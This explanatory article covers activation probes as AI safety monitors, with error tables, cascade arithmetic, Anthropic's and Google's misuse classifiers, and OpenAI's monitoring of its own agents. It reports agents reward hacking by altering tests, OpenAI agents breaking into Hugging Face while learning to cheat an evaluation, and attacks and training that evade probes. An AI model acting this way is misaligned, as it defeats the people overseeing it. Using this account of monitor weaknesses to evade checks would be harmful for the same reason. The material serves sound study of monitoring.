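| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
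| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

The selected probe performed nearly as well as the prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The uncertainties are wide, so the order of the best few monitors could easily change with different test data. The probe's lead over the older designs trained on short inputs is much more secure, since it beat each of them more than 99% of the time when the researchers' training runs were resampled.

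The researchers also used an AI system, AlphaEvolve, to design some of the probes. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that perform best. The researchers gave it the code for an attention probe, and after about 2,500 attempts it had closed roughly half of the gap between that probe and the best possible performance. It independently came up with using the highest scores, and its final design had an overall error of 2.53%.

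When Kramár and colleagues disguised short attacks with publicly known methods, the selected probe missed 2.4% and the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%. The probe did worse than Flash on another set, disguised by a language model, missing 42% compared with Flash's 21%. The researchers say their monitoring methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

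Their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from test sets with a far higher proportion of attacks than ordinary traffic, so they don't show what share of the alarms in the live service are real.

### When almost every request is harmless

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A probe catches 90% of the harmful ones and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 900 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so only

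$$\frac{900}{900 + 9{,}999} \approx 8\%$$

of its flags are right. If the service refused every flagged request, it would turn away about 11 innocent users for each harmful request it stopped.

The service could instead send flagged requests to a larger model to check. Suppose the larger model recognises 95% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would confirm 855 of the 900 harmful requests and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones, so 90% of the final flags would be right. The larger model would process only about one request in 900.

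The drawback is that the larger model let through 45 harmful requests that the probe had caught. The service could make up for some of these misses by lowering the probe's threshold, since a false alarm from the probe no longer means a refusal. But then the larger model would receive many more harmless requests and have more chances to make mistakes.

| Monitor | Requests the larger model reads | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
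|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| Larger model alone | 10,000,000 | 950 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Strict probe, then larger model | 10,899 | 855 | 100 | 90% |
| Loose probe (catches 99%, false positive rate 5%), then larger model | 500,940 | 941 | 5,000 | 16% |

These figures assume that the larger model is no more likely to err on requests the probe has flagged than on others. The arrangement works best when the two monitors make different mistakes, but a harmless request that misleads a probe may also look suspicious to a larger model. If the larger model wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless requests that the strict probe sent it, about 2,000 would remain flagged and only 30% of the final flags would be right.

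### Two ways to divide the work

Kramár and colleagues give their probe two thresholds. It passes requests that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the uncertain cases in between to a prompted language model. When the probe referred 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower measured error than either monitor alone. They also report that a combination can beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, though the uncertainties overlap here too. Referring more cases to the language model reduced the error only up to a point, after which it rose again, perhaps because the probe is better than the language model at some of the cases the probe is sure about.

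Anthropic sends every exchange that its probe finds suspicious to a larger classifier, including those the probe is sure about. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe reads activations throughout the exchange, including while Claude writes its reply. The larger classifier is a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. For exchanges that reach it, the final score combines both judgements:

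$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A positive score is evidence of harm, and a negative score is evidence against it. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is $1.1 - 1.35 = -0.25$. With a threshold of zero, the exchange would continue even though the probe's score was positive.

Training a probe to judge a reply before it is finished is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange. Two exchanges can share a harmless opening even if only one later becomes harmful, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on that opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the most weight to the points where the probe gives the highest scores for harm, which lets it score the opening as harmless. They also average scores over 16 tokens in training, so that one accidental high score matters less.

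A probe of this kind takes very little computation to run. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that one reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate monitor. Anthropic had earlier found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

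Cunningham and colleagues tested the full system on real traffic between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026, in a *shadow deployment*, meaning that its decisions didn't affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. In 10 million exchanges, that would be 550,000 referrals and 5,000 flags. If 1,000 of those exchanges were harmful, as in the example above, at most a fifth of the flags could be right. Nobody knows how many exchanges were actually harmful, so we can't tell from the flag rate how accurate the flags are.

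The system used about a fortieth of the compute of a single large classifier that reads everything. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that it would add roughly 1% extra compute if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the company's original system. The paper also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%.

The probe probably didn't cause that drop. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, a newer version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, and a two-stage system with a small language model in place of the probe refused 0.036%. The systems guarded different models, so the refusal rates aren't strictly comparable, but the probe's clearest benefit is cutting compute to an eighth of what that two-stage system uses.

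Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to get past the final system and found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The single large classifier had two in 226,000 attempts. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, there would still be about a 48% chance of finding one or none in the final system, so these tests can't show that it is more robust. They suggest that Anthropic made the defence run on much less compute without obviously weakening it.

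The probe also seems to make different mistakes from a classifier that reads text. On a collection of attempted attacks, its scores matched the Haiku classifier's less closely than two text classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone.

### Monitoring requests and monitoring aims

In the probe experiments, another classifier read the text of each exchange and labeled it harmful or not, and the probe learned to find whatever in Claude's activations predicts those labels. Some of what it finds may be little more than the subject of the request, since it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. Anthropic compares the probe's readings to Claude's "gut intuitions" about a request, which is a stronger description than the training data supports.

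A monitor that only recovers the input text from a model's activations may be good enough for blocking misuse, because its job is to classify that text. An activation oracle that only recovers the input text gives an overseer no new information about the target model.

The bank could build a monitor like this to detect customers who want to get into someone else's account. Its staff could label past requests, and the labels would stay the same whichever model the bank used. To build a probe that detects whether the assistant intends to mislead a customer, the bank would need examples in which it already knew the assistant's intent, which it could not determine from the replies alone.

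Products therefore test access more thoroughly than the other three requirements. They show that a monitor can obtain useful activations for every request, quickly and at a price the company will pay. They test interpretation only for concepts that people or other models can label from text. They hardly test adjustment, because blocking a reply doesn't change the model's internal states.

Developers test whether a deployed probe keeps working as users change what they send, but not whether it would still work after training that rewards the model for a low probe score. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, which compares the Google and Anthropic systems, notes that both address misuse but neither addresses a model learning to evade its probe through reinforcement learning.

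### How OpenAI watches its own agents

A monitor that checks users' requests helps little when an agent does something nobody asked for. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to learn how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes the incident and stresses that the agents acted autonomously.

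OpenAI's internal monitoring uses both activations and text. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the lowest layer, followed by a model that reviews the agents' work, an AI agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response. *Rogue AI Agents* adds that the activation classifiers inspect every token the model produces and escalate concerning signals. Google and Anthropic divide the work similarly, but OpenAI's monitors are meant to detect misaligned or unauthorised behaviour by the company's own models.

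OpenAI has reason to monitor more than its models' written reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), its researchers say they have also relied on this reasoning so far, but expect it to become harder to monitor as models improve. They measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well models can control what they write in it. Base models that predict text better also solved problems better without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning could increase models' control over the reasoning they write. The researchers call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

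*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a released model, in which OpenAI acknowledges a decrease in monitorability. OpenAI treats the model's underlying alignment as the main way to avoid harm and monitoring as an additional layer of protection.

Whether probes can make up for the loss depends partly on what developers can label. Goodfire reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and has built probes that detect it as an agent works. These probes come closer to the aims of monitoring than Google's and Anthropic's do, because their signal concerns the model's own conduct. Researchers can often label reward hacking from what an agent did, for example by checking whether it altered the tests it was supposed to pass. But a signal that accompanies cheating does not by itself establish that the model represents its action as cheating, although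 Goodfire's title implies that the model does.
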